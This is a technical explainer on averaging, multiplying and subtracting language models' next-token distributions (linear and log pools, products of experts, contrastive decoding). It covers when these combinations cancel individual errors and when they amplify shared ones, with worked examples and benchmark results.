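# When combining or contrasting model distributions improves reliability and when it amplifies errors

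## Background: adding, multiplying and subtracting model distributions

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the model's next-token distribution. Several models' distributions can be merged into one by averaging or multiplying the probabilities. One can also subtract a weaker model from a stronger one, so that the text moves away from whatever the weaker model does badly. People mostly use these methods to make output more reliable, with fewer false statements, less toxic or repetitive text, and more consistent verdicts when models grade other models. This sometimes works, but sometimes the combination makes a mistake more confidently than any of the models did alone.

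### From scores to words

The network inside a language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

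Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Adding 5 to all four logits above would not change their probabilities. Arithmetic on logits is therefore arithmetic on log-probabilities, and papers that seem to use different methods often use the same one in different notation.

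A decoding method picks the next token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest probability, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments whose lengths are proportional to the token probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Greedy decoding tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Plain sampling can pick very unlikely tokens, because the probabilities of the many rare tokens add up. If rare tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

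A common remedy is temperature. The user divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. The ratios between their probabilities grow, but the order of the tokens stays the same, so temperature affects sampling but not greedy decoding. Likewise, combining models changes the output of greedy decoding only if it changes the top token.

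### One formula, and the average beside it

Temperature raises one model's probabilities to a power. Most of the methods in this subject do the same with several models and multiply the results. For a token x and models 1 to k:

combined p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₖ(x)^wₖ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, we divide by the total over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is called the log pool, and each model in it is a member. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) can treat any system that adds logits before the softmax as a log pool. The kind of combination depends on the weights.

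When the weights are positive and sum to 1, the formula averages the members' log-probabilities, so combining two copies of the same model gives back that model unchanged.

When the weights sum to more than 1, the formula also sharpens the distribution. Combining two copies of a model, each with weight 1, squares its probabilities, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, even though the second copy adds no information. In general, weights that sum to s are equivalent to weights rescaled to sum to 1, followed by a temperature of 1/s. In a product of experts every weight is 1, so a product of five experts applies a temperature of 1/5.

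A negative weight turns the product into a division. Tokens to which the negatively weighted model assigns high probability become less likely, and tokens to which it assigns low probability become more likely. In contrastive decoding, the stronger model is called the expert and the weaker one the amateur. The score of a token is (1+λ) × expert logit − λ × amateur logit, where the contrast strength λ sets how much to subtract. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) shows for a closely related rule that adding a logit multiplies by a probability, subtracting one divides by it, and the constants drop out when the result is rescaled.

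The linear pool is the plain alternative, a weighted average of the probabilities themselves:

combined p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₖpₖ(x)

In a weighted average of model distributions, which statisticians also call a mixture, the weights are never negative and always sum to 1. Unlike the product, the average can be sampled by picking one member at random for each token, with the weights as probabilities, and sampling from that member alone. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*. Only one model has to run at each step, which in their tests was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as computing the average. The shortcut doesn't work for greedy decoding, where every member must run to find the most probable token in the average.

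*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the linear and log pools in one family. Each pool in the family raises every model's probability to a power τ, takes the weighted average, raises the result to the power 1/τ and rescales. Setting τ = 1 gives the linear pool, and as τ shrinks towards 0 the pool approaches the log pool with weights that sum to 1.

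In an invented example, two models continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with one of three tokens. Model E gives "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and model A gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The linear pool with equal weights gives "Sydney" a probability of (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.60. The log pool with weights of one half multiplies each token's two probabilities and takes the square root: √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.592, √(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.283 and √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.100. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.974, gives the pooled probabilities.

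| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log pool, weights ½ and ½ | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Product of experts, weights 1 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The two pools hardly differ here, which is typical when the members' distributions are fairly close. The visible jump comes from letting the weights sum to 2. The pools differ more when one member gives a token a probability near zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5), where the log pool is about (0.03, 0.97), while a plain average would be (0.25, 0.75). The later discussion of subtraction uses models E and A again, with A as the amateur.

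### Distributions, votes and scores

All the methods so far combine distributions, so they need the members' probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. Alisa Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 for their 2021 paper *DExperts*, but OpenAI's interface showed them only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, and they had to work within those. The members must also split text into the same tokens. Different model families usually do not, and the survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) treats this mismatch of vocabularies as a substantial obstacle to averaging.

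Model distributions can be combined at every token or over whole answers, and the results can differ widely. In a small demonstration, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two distributions, hoping for physicists who were also authors. They scored 200 completions both ways. Multiplying token by token favoured words that were likely under both prompts at that moment, such as "a", and so put too much probability on "a great guy." Multiplying the probabilities of finished completions favoured "Carl Sagan." They also scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Those scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-completion product and 0.09 with the token-by-token product. This is one pair of prompts on an old model, but the cause is general, because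 a token-by-token product doesn't take into account how the sentence will end. Most systems still combine token by token because the exact whole-text version requires a sum over every possible string.

Voting is simpler. Each model writes out its final answer, and the most common answer is chosen. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents majority voting as the option for tasks that require a discrete decision. Voting needs neither probabilities nor a common vocabulary, so it works with any models that produce text. But it discards information. With greedy decoding, models E and A both vote for "Sydney", and the votes don't show that E gave "Canberra" almost as high a probability.

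Scores can be combined when models act as judges. Each model scores a piece of work, often by another model, and the scores are averaged or the lowest is taken. This produces a verdict rather than text, so an error in it can affect a published ranking or the training of the next model.

### Where the methods come from

Statisticians studied this problem before language models existed. They call it opinion pooling, where several forecasters give probabilities for the same event and a decision-maker needs one number. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist who has to advise the governor of Florida when three hurricane models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35% and the log pool about 31%. Christian Genest wrote about the log pool in 1984, and Genest and James Zidek published a critical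 review of the field in 1986.

Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, brought multiplication into machine learning. Hinton objected that averaging always makes distributions vaguer. In a product, each model can enforce a single constraint and be vague about everything else. For sentences, one model might ensure that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number, and only sentences that satisfy both keep a high probability. Earlier statistical work had looked for good weights for existing forecasters, whereas Hinton trained the models together so that they would complement one another. Work on combining language models has largely returned to combining existing models, since most users cannot retrain them.

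Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a negative weight to steer a model away from toxic text. They further trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic internet comments, then subtracted its logits from those of the original, using the formula above with λ = 2. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 52% to 19%. The text also became less natural, as its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25 to 52. Adding a third model, trained on non-toxic comments, lowered the chance of toxic text to 13% and the perplexity to 32, so part of the loss in naturalness came from subtracting a poorly matched model.

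In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) dropped the special training and subtracted an ordinary small model from a large one of the same family, for instance a 125-million-parameter model from a 13-billion-parameter one. They reasoned that large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off topic, and that small models do so more often, so the difference between the two should favor text without those faults. They ranked tokens by the plain difference in log-probability, which is the limit of the ranking given by the formula with λ as λ grows. Subtraction is older than either paper. As Li and colleagues note, a 2016 decoding rule sometimes used in dialogue systems is a special case of their method, in which a model is subtracted from itself and the subtracted copy sees less of the preceding text.

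### Shared and individual errors

Suppose you ask three people for the time. One watch is two minutes fast, another is three minutes slow, and the third is right. The average is off by twenty seconds, closer than two of the three watches. Now suppose the clocks went forward last night and all three people forgot to change their watches. The average is now about an hour slow, and because the three answers agree closely, you are less likely to doubt it.

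The small deviations are individual errors, which each member makes independently of the others. The missing hour is a shared error, which several members make on the same input and in the same direction. Language models have many chances to share errors because their training text overlaps and developers often train one model on another's output.

The capital of Australia is Canberra, so models E and A are both wrong to favor "Sydney". E alone gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.50. The linear pool raises that to 0.60 and the product of experts raises it to 0.80. If A's distribution is instead (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), only E makes the error, and the linear pool gives "Canberra" 0.55 while the product gives it 0.72. The product amplifies the shared error more than the pool does, but it also corrects E's error more strongly when A doesn't share it. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive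 Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) states that a product can fit the data well even if each member wastes much of its probability, "provided different experts waste probability in different regions."

Averaging and multiplying can cancel errors specific to individual models, but they leave shared errors in place, and multiplying can make those errors more probable. By contrast, subtracting a weaker model's distribution from a stronger model's can remove an error only if both models make it and the weaker one makes it more strongly.

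## Choosing between averaging and multiplying

Anyone who combines models with positive weights must first choose between averaging and multiplying their probabilities. The choice matters most when one model gives a token a high probability and another gives it almost none.

### A family of means

Chan and colleagues use a family of pools in which τ = 1 gives the average and τ near 0 gives the product. As τ falls towards −∞, each token's score approaches the lowest probability that any model assigns it, and as τ rises towards +∞, the score approaches the highest.

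Every rule in the family is the best compromise between the members under some measure of distance. For the product and the average, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all tokens x, and the result is zero when q and p are identical. The order of q and p matters because the divergence becomes very large when q gives substantial probability to a token that p nearly excludes, but stays moderate when their roles are reversed.

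The log pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(pool‖member), which grows steeply if the pool keeps a token that some member nearly excludes. The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(member‖pool), which grows steeply if the pool drops a token that some member makes likely. Pooling by the minimum or the maximum depends only on the largest ratio between the pool and a member at any token.

| Rule | τ | What it minimises | Type |
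|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | largest ratio of pool to member | consensus-seeking |
| Log pool | 0 | weighted sum of KL(pool‖member) | consensus-seeking |
| Linear pool | 1 | weighted sum of KL(member‖pool) | coverage-seeking |
| Maximum | +∞ | largest ratio of member to pool | coverage-seeking |

Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ ≤ 0 consensus-seeking, because a token has zero probability in the pool if any member gives it zero probability. With a coverage-seeking rule, a token has nonzero probability in the pool if at least one member gives it nonzero probability.

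### The veto

In the earlier question about Australia's capital, model E assigns probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, so it favours the wrong city. Model B assigns (0.001, 0.899, 0.100), which nearly excludes "Sydney". With equal weights summing to 1, the linear pool still gives "Sydney" 25%, because it keeps half of E's probability regardless of B. The log pool gives it 3%, because B's very low probability pulls down the product, which in this case corrects E's error.

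The same mechanism can suppress the right answer. Suppose model D assigns probabilities (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) and model C assigns (0.60, 0.001, 0.399). The average still ranks "Canberra" first, with 43%, but the log pool ranks it last, with 7%.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Minimum | Log pool | Linear pool | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and B (B nearly excludes "Sydney") | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
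| D and C (C nearly excludes "Canberra") | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Combining B with C in a log pool gives 79% to "Melbourne", which neither model ranked first. This happens because each model assigns very little probability to the other's first choice. The linear pool gives "Melbourne" 25%.

In the log pool, a low probability from one member can push a token's score arbitrarily close to zero, however high the other member's probability is. With two equal weights, each tenfold cut in one member's probability divides the token's score by about 3. In the linear pool, the token always keeps at least half of the other member's probability. A smaller weight reduces a member's effect on the log pool, but if that member gives a token zero probability, the token's score is zero at any positive weight.

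A near-zero probability may reflect knowledge, a gap in the training data, or a technical accident. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of one such accident in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They combined two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, whose vocabularies hold 151,665 and 131,072 tokens but share only 63,552. A common workaround merges the two vocabularies and gives each model a probability of zero for the tokens it lacks. Multiplying the distributions then gives zero probability to every token that either model lacks, so about 70% of the merged vocabulary can never appear.

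On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models scored 71.3% and 76.7% on their own. The product of the padded distributions scored 27.6%, while the average scored 80.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the product fell to 1.9%, while the average matched the better model at 42.7%. But on ACPBench, a planning test, both rules scored about 26%, while each model alone scored above 36%.

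### Filters, synonyms and the order of operations

Statisticians have long compared pooling rules by whether the order of operations changes the result. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys this literature, in which two properties stand out.

When new evidence arrives, we can update each member by Bayes' rule and then pool, or pool first and then update the result. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) traces the term to a 1964 paper by Madansky. The log pool is externally Bayesian when its weights sum to 1. Updating multiplies every member's probability for x by the same likelihood L(x), and the product of L(x) raised to each weight is L(x). Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that,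 under certain regularity conditions, no other rule has this property.

For language models, a familiar case is a filter that blocks some tokens and rescales the rest. Suppose it blocks "Sydney". If we filter models D and C separately and then average them, "Canberra" gets 47%, less than "Melbourne". If we average first and then filter, "Canberra" gets 65% and becomes the most likely answer. Averaging first gives D more influence because D had 90% of its probability on the remaining cities, while C had only 40%. The log pool gives "Canberra" 17% in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that the order of filtering and log pooling never changes the result, whatever the weights.

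The linear pool has a different advantage, the marginalisation property. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief (2013)* defines this to mean that an event covering several outcomes gets the same probability whether we add up the outcomes' probabilities within each member and then pool, or pool first and then add them up. McConway proved that when there are three or more outcomes, only a weighted average has this property.

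The log pool's result can depend heavily on how the options are grouped. In the earlier example, the log pool of B and C gives "Melbourne" 79%, but only 21% if each model first merges "Sydney" and "Canberra" into "another city". The average gives 25% either way. This matters because language models can phrase one answer in several ways. If one model almost always writes "12" and another almost always writes "twelve", each gives the other's wording a very low probability, so multiplying them can discard an answer on which they agree.

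*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula has both properties. It also relays an objection from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution doesn't represent any one person's belief, so we have no reason to expect it to behave as if it did.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians (2013)* argues against the marginalisation property with an example. Someone asks two professors for probabilities and includes a question about whether Nixon was an extraterrestrial, to find out which of them is eccentric. If one professor gives that a positive probability, the sensible weights are 0 for that professor and 1 for the other. Without the extra question, equal weights might be reasonable. A rule with fixed weights and the marginalisation property gives the same result with or without the extra question, so it ignores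 what the answers reveal about the professors.

*Support for geometric pooling* offers an argument for the log pool. When agents start from a common prior, receive private information and announce their updated beliefs, the log pool matches the result of a full Bayesian analysis of those announcements, under certain assumptions. Models trained on overlapping text fit this setting poorly because they share much of their information.

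These arguments don't settle whether to average or multiply, but they affect how to do each. A designer using a linear pool has to decide whether to apply filters before or after averaging. When using a log pool, it helps to merge different wordings of the same answer before multiplying.

### Why samples from an average can't beat the best member

Averaging has a hard limit, which Chan and colleagues derive in one line. A model's expected accuracy on a question is the total probability it gives to correct answers. Adding up the linear pool's probabilities for those answers gives

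accuracy of the pool = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where aᵢ is the accuracy of member i. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so samples from the pool can't be right more often than samples from the best member. With members at 70% and 50% and equal weights, the pool is right 60% of the time.

Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member and the group does what that member says. Suppose we score a pool for each member by the average log-probability that the member gives to the pool's output, with the member's score for its own output as the baseline. They prove that a linear pool can't beat the baseline for one member without falling below it for another. A log pool can beat it for every member at once, provided there are at least three possible outcomes.

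The product has no such ceiling on accuracy. Suppose two models each assign 40% probability to the right answer and the remaining 60% to wrong answers that the other model rules out. Samples from the average are right 40% of the time, and samples from the product are always right. But the product can also do worse than every member. Suppose one model assigns 90% probability to the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the other assigns it 0.1%, and on a second question these probabilities are swapped. Each model's expected accuracy over the two questions is 45%, and the log pool's is 9%.

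The limit on averaging applies to sampling but not to greedy decoding, as a milder version of the example shows. On one question, the first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.4, with the rest on a single wrong answer. On the next question, the probabilities are swapped. With greedy decoding, each model gets one question right. The average gives the right answer 0.65 both times, so greedy decoding from the average gets both right. Similarly, a majority vote can be more accurate than its best voter because it discards the minority's answers, whereas sampling would reproduce them in proportion to their votes.

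### Tokens or whole answers

The derivation also assumes that the average is over whole answers. Sampling from that average means picking one member at the start and using it to generate the entire text. Most systems instead average at every token, which amounts to picking a member again for each token. The limit holds exactly for per-token averaging only when the answer is a single token.

The difference between combining token by token and combining whole answers is larger for products because of the rescaling. When we multiply two next-token distributions, the results add up to less than 1, and their total measures how much the models overlap at that point. Rescaling restores the sum to 1 and discards that measurement. A token-by-token product therefore doesn't penalize a phrase that leads the models to disagree, while a product over whole answers penalizes it heavily.

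In an invented example with weights of 1, one model continues "My favorite physicist is" and another continues "My favorite author is". Both start with "a" 80% of the time and with "Carl" 20% of the time. After "Carl", both always write "Sagan". After "a", the model with the physicist prompt writes "great scientist" 99% of the time and "great novelist" 1% of the time, and the model with the author prompt does the reverse.

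Multiplying the two models' distributions token by token gives "Carl" a probability of 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%. Multiplying their probabilities for whole answers gives "Carl Sagan" a score of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each of the two answers that start with "a" scores 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.006. After rescaling the scores to sum to 1, "Carl Sagan" has a probability of 76%. The token-by-token product favors "a" because the models don't disagree until a later token.

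The same pattern explains the GPT-2 demonstration by Chan and colleagues. The whole-answer product had a correlation of 0.958 with the intended meaning, while the token-by-token product's correlation was 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Sampling whole answers

Since nobody can compute the whole-answer product exactly, Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method that grows many texts in parallel and keeps a running weight for each:

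1. Start with a number of empty texts, say ten, all with the same weight.
2. For each text, combine the members' next-token distributions by the chosen rule, rescale, and draw a token.
3. Multiply the text's weight by the total that the rescaling threw away.
4. If a few texts now hold most of the weight, draw a new set of ten from the old set, with repeats, in proportion to the weights. Then make the weights equal again.
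5. Repeat from step 2 until every text has ended. The weighted texts stand in for the whole-answer distribution.

In the Carl Sagan example, about 94 of 100 texts would start with "a". At the following token the members barely overlap, and each of those texts drops to about 2% of its earlier weight. The six "Carl" texts keep their full weight and end up with 76% of the total, as they should. With a single text, the method reduces to ordinary token-by-token combination. As the number of texts grows, it converges on the exact distribution. In tests by Chan and colleagues, the quality of the approximation levelled off between 10 and 25 texts. With ten texts, skipping step 4 barely changed accuracy.

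To combine models with different tokenisers, Chan and colleagues first convert each one into a model that predicts the next byte, the basic unit in which computers store text. The probability of a string of bytes is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. They approximate this sum by following only the most promising sequences.

Combining models is much slower than running one. On a task that asks for structured data, a single model took about 0.3 seconds per answer, and token-by-token combination took about 2 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo with ten texts took just under 5 seconds on tokens and between 76 and 155 seconds on bytes. Chijiwa and colleagues offer a faster way to give models a shared vocabulary. They convert each model to the tokens that all members have in common, using a method that in theory leaves the probability of every text unchanged. With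 ordinary token-by-token combination of Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, this produced 33.5 bytes per second, compared with 17.0 when working in bytes.

### What the experiments found

Chan and colleagues tested the rules on three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, writing SQL queries, producing JSON data, GSM8K, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. Each combination gave equal weight to two members, either one model with two prompts or two models with the same prompt. They used 100 questions per task, ten texts per question and five repetitions, and measured how much probability each combination gave to correct answers.

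The table shows the combinations of two prompts. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of the better prompt alone, the log pool, and the linear pool, in that order.

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 37.1 / 41.2 / 37.5 | 13.6 / 15.8 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 28.5 / 27.3 |
| SQL queries | 36.9 / 41.9 / 39.3 | 54.5 / 56.2 / 52.4 | 36.4 / 35.7 / 33.6 |
| JSON | 86.1 / 88.9 / 86.9 | 95.9 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 87.1 / 86.1 |
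| GSM8K | 73.6 / 78.1 / 73.4 | 84.8 / 77.2 / 75.0 | 15.4 / 33.1 / 3.9 |
| MMLU | 58.3 / 54.5 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 72.8 / 71.9 | 77.2 / 75.3 / 74.2 |

The log pool beat the linear pool in 14 of the 15 cells and tied in the other. The log pool beat the better prompt in 8 cells, the minimum in 9 and the linear pool in 4. Chan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on MMLU, where no rule beat the better prompt on any model. That description is generous, since Qwen also lost more than seven points on GSM8K. Still, the better prompt is a strict baseline, because a user would not know in advance which prompt is better.

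The jump for Phi-4 on GSM8K should also be interpreted with caution. A score of 15% is very low for a model of that size on school maths, so the two prompts probably caused answer-formatting problems, and the product may have fixed some of them. The linear pool's score on GSM8K also shows how rough an approximation ten texts can be. In theory it should equal the mean of the two prompts' scores, about 10%, but it was 3.9%. On SQL with Llama, the error went the other way and put the linear pool above its theoretical maximum.

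To explain the MMLU results, Chan and colleagues suggest that multiplying helps most when both members give the right answer a moderate probability, because the product can then concentrate on it. There is little to gain if one member already succeeds or both fail. Their question-by-question plots support this. Both prompts did moderately well on many of Llama's questions, while Qwen, which gained less, had questions that mostly fell at the extremes.

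Pairing different models gave similar gains to pairing prompts. With the minimum rule, adding prompts beyond the second raised accuracy further for Llama and Phi-4 but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and SQL. Approximating the combined distribution more closely mostly raised accuracy for the product and the minimum, but not for the average or the maximum. For example, the product's accuracy on word sorting with Phi-4 rose from 26.2% token by token to 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo.

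### With greedy decoding the gap disappears

Chijiwa and colleagues compared products and averages in a different setting, token by token with greedy decoding. These are their results for the larger of two model pairs, after converting both models to their common vocabulary.

| Accuracy in percent | GSM8K | MATH | ACPBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
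| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Product | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |
| Average | 81.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 42.6 |

The average scores slightly higher than the product on all four tests. Across both model pairs and both methods of conversion (common tokens and bytes), the average scores higher in 9 of 16 comparisons and the product in 7. MATH and ACPBench had only 700 questions each, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, neither rule is better under greedy decoding once the vocabularies match.

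The average also beat the best member on GSM8K by five points, which would be impossible for samples from a whole-answer average. Perhaps half of that gain came from changing the vocabulary rather than combining models, since converting Falcon3-7B alone to a smaller vocabulary raised its score to about 79%. The conversion preserves the probabilities of texts, but greedy decoding can still produce a different text.

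Multiplying distributions does not reliably improve accuracy either. Chijiwa and colleagues multiplied the distributions of Falcon3-7B and OLMo2-13B over their common vocabulary, and the combination scored 69.4% on GSM8K, lower than either model alone (OLMo2-13B scored 71.9%).

The two studies have different results for averaging largely because they measure different things. Chan and colleagues sampled their answers, at a temperature of 0.7 on GSM8K and 1 on every other task. Sampling regularly picks poor tokens, and a product removes many of those because the other member gives them little probability. Greedy decoding mostly avoids such tokens anyway. Sampling can lower accuracy a great deal. Falcon3-7B alone scored 76.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, but 47.5% when Chijiwa and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. A single model at a lower temperature might therefore provide some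 of the product's advantage with far less computation. Chan and colleagues compared their pools with single prompts at the same temperature, so their results can't rule this out. Neither study tested reasoning models or any model above 14 billion parameters.

For varied samples, the log pool is the better starting point, preferably applied to whole answers if the budget allows. With greedy decoding, the choice depends more on why members assign near-zero probabilities. If the cause is missing vocabulary, different wording or gaps in training, averaging is safer. If each member reliably detects a different kind of mistake, multiplying lets its low probabilities suppress those mistakes.

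## Setting the weights without counting evidence twice

Anyone using a log pool has to choose the total weight, which is 1 for an average and k for a product of k experts, and how to divide it among the models. The right total depends on how much the models' evidence overlaps.

### When full weights are right

Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and two models each give "yes" a probability of 80%. Each model's evidence has moved the odds of "yes" from 1:1 to 4:1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their effects, so the combined odds are 16:1, a probability of about 94%. The product of experts gives the same result: 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

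Now suppose both models rely on the same news article. The second model adds no new evidence, so the answer should stay at 80%. A log pool with weights of one half gives 80%, but with weights of one it counts the article twice and still gives 94%.

Independence here means independence given the truth. Two good models will often agree because both are often right, and that does no harm. The problem arises if, on questions where the answer is "no", one model is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong.

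Full weights also require calibrated members, meaning that events to which a model gives 80% happen 80% of the time. And the prior, the probability before any evidence, must count only once. Each member's probability already includes the prior, so a sum over k members includes it k times, and we have to subtract the extra copies:

pooled log-odds = sum of the members' log-odds − (k−1) × prior log-odds

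*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives the same −(k−1) term for a broad class of forecasting problems. Its example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two models with independent evidence each forecast a 40% chance of rain. Each has raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 4:1, so the right forecast is 80%. Multiplying the two forecasts without the correction gives 31%, which is lower than either forecast, even though both models' evidence raised the chance of rain.

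Language models have a similar problem with common words. A model gives "the" a fairly high probability in many contexts, and a product of five models counts that advantage five times. In principle, we could correct this by dividing by the models' shared prior four times, but nobody knows exactly what that prior is.

### Overlapping evidence

Most groups of models fall somewhere between fully independent and identical evidence. A simple case shows how to adjust the weights. Suppose each model's evidence is a single number, centred on +μ if the answer is "yes" and −μ if it is "no", with Gaussian noise of the same size for every model. Any two models' noise has correlation ρ. With an even prior, the right combination is

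pooled log-odds = (sum of the members' log-odds) / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

The denominator measures how much correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. Averaging k numbers with independent noise divides the variance by k, and correlation multiplies the remaining variance by 1 + (k−1)ρ.

In the example, each model's log-odds are log 4 = 1.39, so the two sum to 2.77. With ρ = 0.5, we divide that sum by 1.5 and get 1.85, which is a probability of about 86%. The table shows the right answer when every model gives "yes" a probability of 80%.

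| Correlation ρ | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the pairwise correlation between models is ρ = 0.5, k models count as k/(1+(k−1)ρ) independent votes, which is always less than 2. Even a thousand models that each give an answer 80% probability therefore justify a combined probability of no more than about 94%.

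Full weights do the most damage when the shared evidence is misleading. Suppose the models all rely on one source that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, they are all wrong on the same 200, which matches a single model's 80% confidence. A product of two models has 94% confidence, which implies about 59 errors, and a product of five has 99.9%, which implies about one. On the 200 misleading questions, the product of five gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, compared with 20% from a single model.

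Double counting can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose three models read the same article and each give "yes" 80%, while two others have independent evidence and each give it 20%. Combining all five at full weight gives "yes" 80%. If we count the article only once, there is one source for "yes" and two against, and the result falls to 20%.

### Joint training and separate training

Hinton's products of experts use full weights and avoid this problem because their members learn together. In the 2002 paper, Hinton adjusts each member to raise its probability for the training data and lower it for samples that the whole product generates. If two members both give high probability to the same kind of nonsense, the product generates a lot of it, and training lowers that probability. Even if two members ended up identical, each would learn roughly the square root of the right distribution,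 so their product would be roughly correct.

Nobody has adjusted separately trained language models in this way. Each model has learned to match the data on its own, so a product of two near-copies is close to the square of the right distribution. Hinton considers starting from separately trained members and says that their distributions then "need to be raised to a fractional power", which means weights below 1. In Hinton's simulations, separately trained members were also a worse starting point for joint training than random, very vague ones.

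### Dividing the weight between models

If the weights sum to 1, we still have to choose how much each model gets. *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (Heskes, 1998) starts from an exact identity. When error is measured by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, the log pool's error equals the weighted average of its members' errors minus a term that measures how much the members disagree with the pool. That term is never negative, so the pool's error is never greater than the weighted average.

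When the models are fairly similar, the pool's error is approximately quadratic in the weights. For two models with errors E₁ and E₂, it is

error of the pool ≈ w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ − w₁w₂D

where D is the divergence between the two models, averaged over both directions. The best weight for the first model is ½ + (E₂ − E₁)/(2D). Suppose E₁ = 0.30, E₂ = 0.40 and D = 0.20. The first model then gets a weight of 0.75, and the pool's error is about 0.29, slightly better than the best member's. If D is only 0.10, the first model gets all the weight. A weaker model is therefore worth including only if it differs enough from the stronger one. If D is smaller still, the formula gives the weaker model a negative weight, which amounts to subtracting it, but Heskes's method rules this out.

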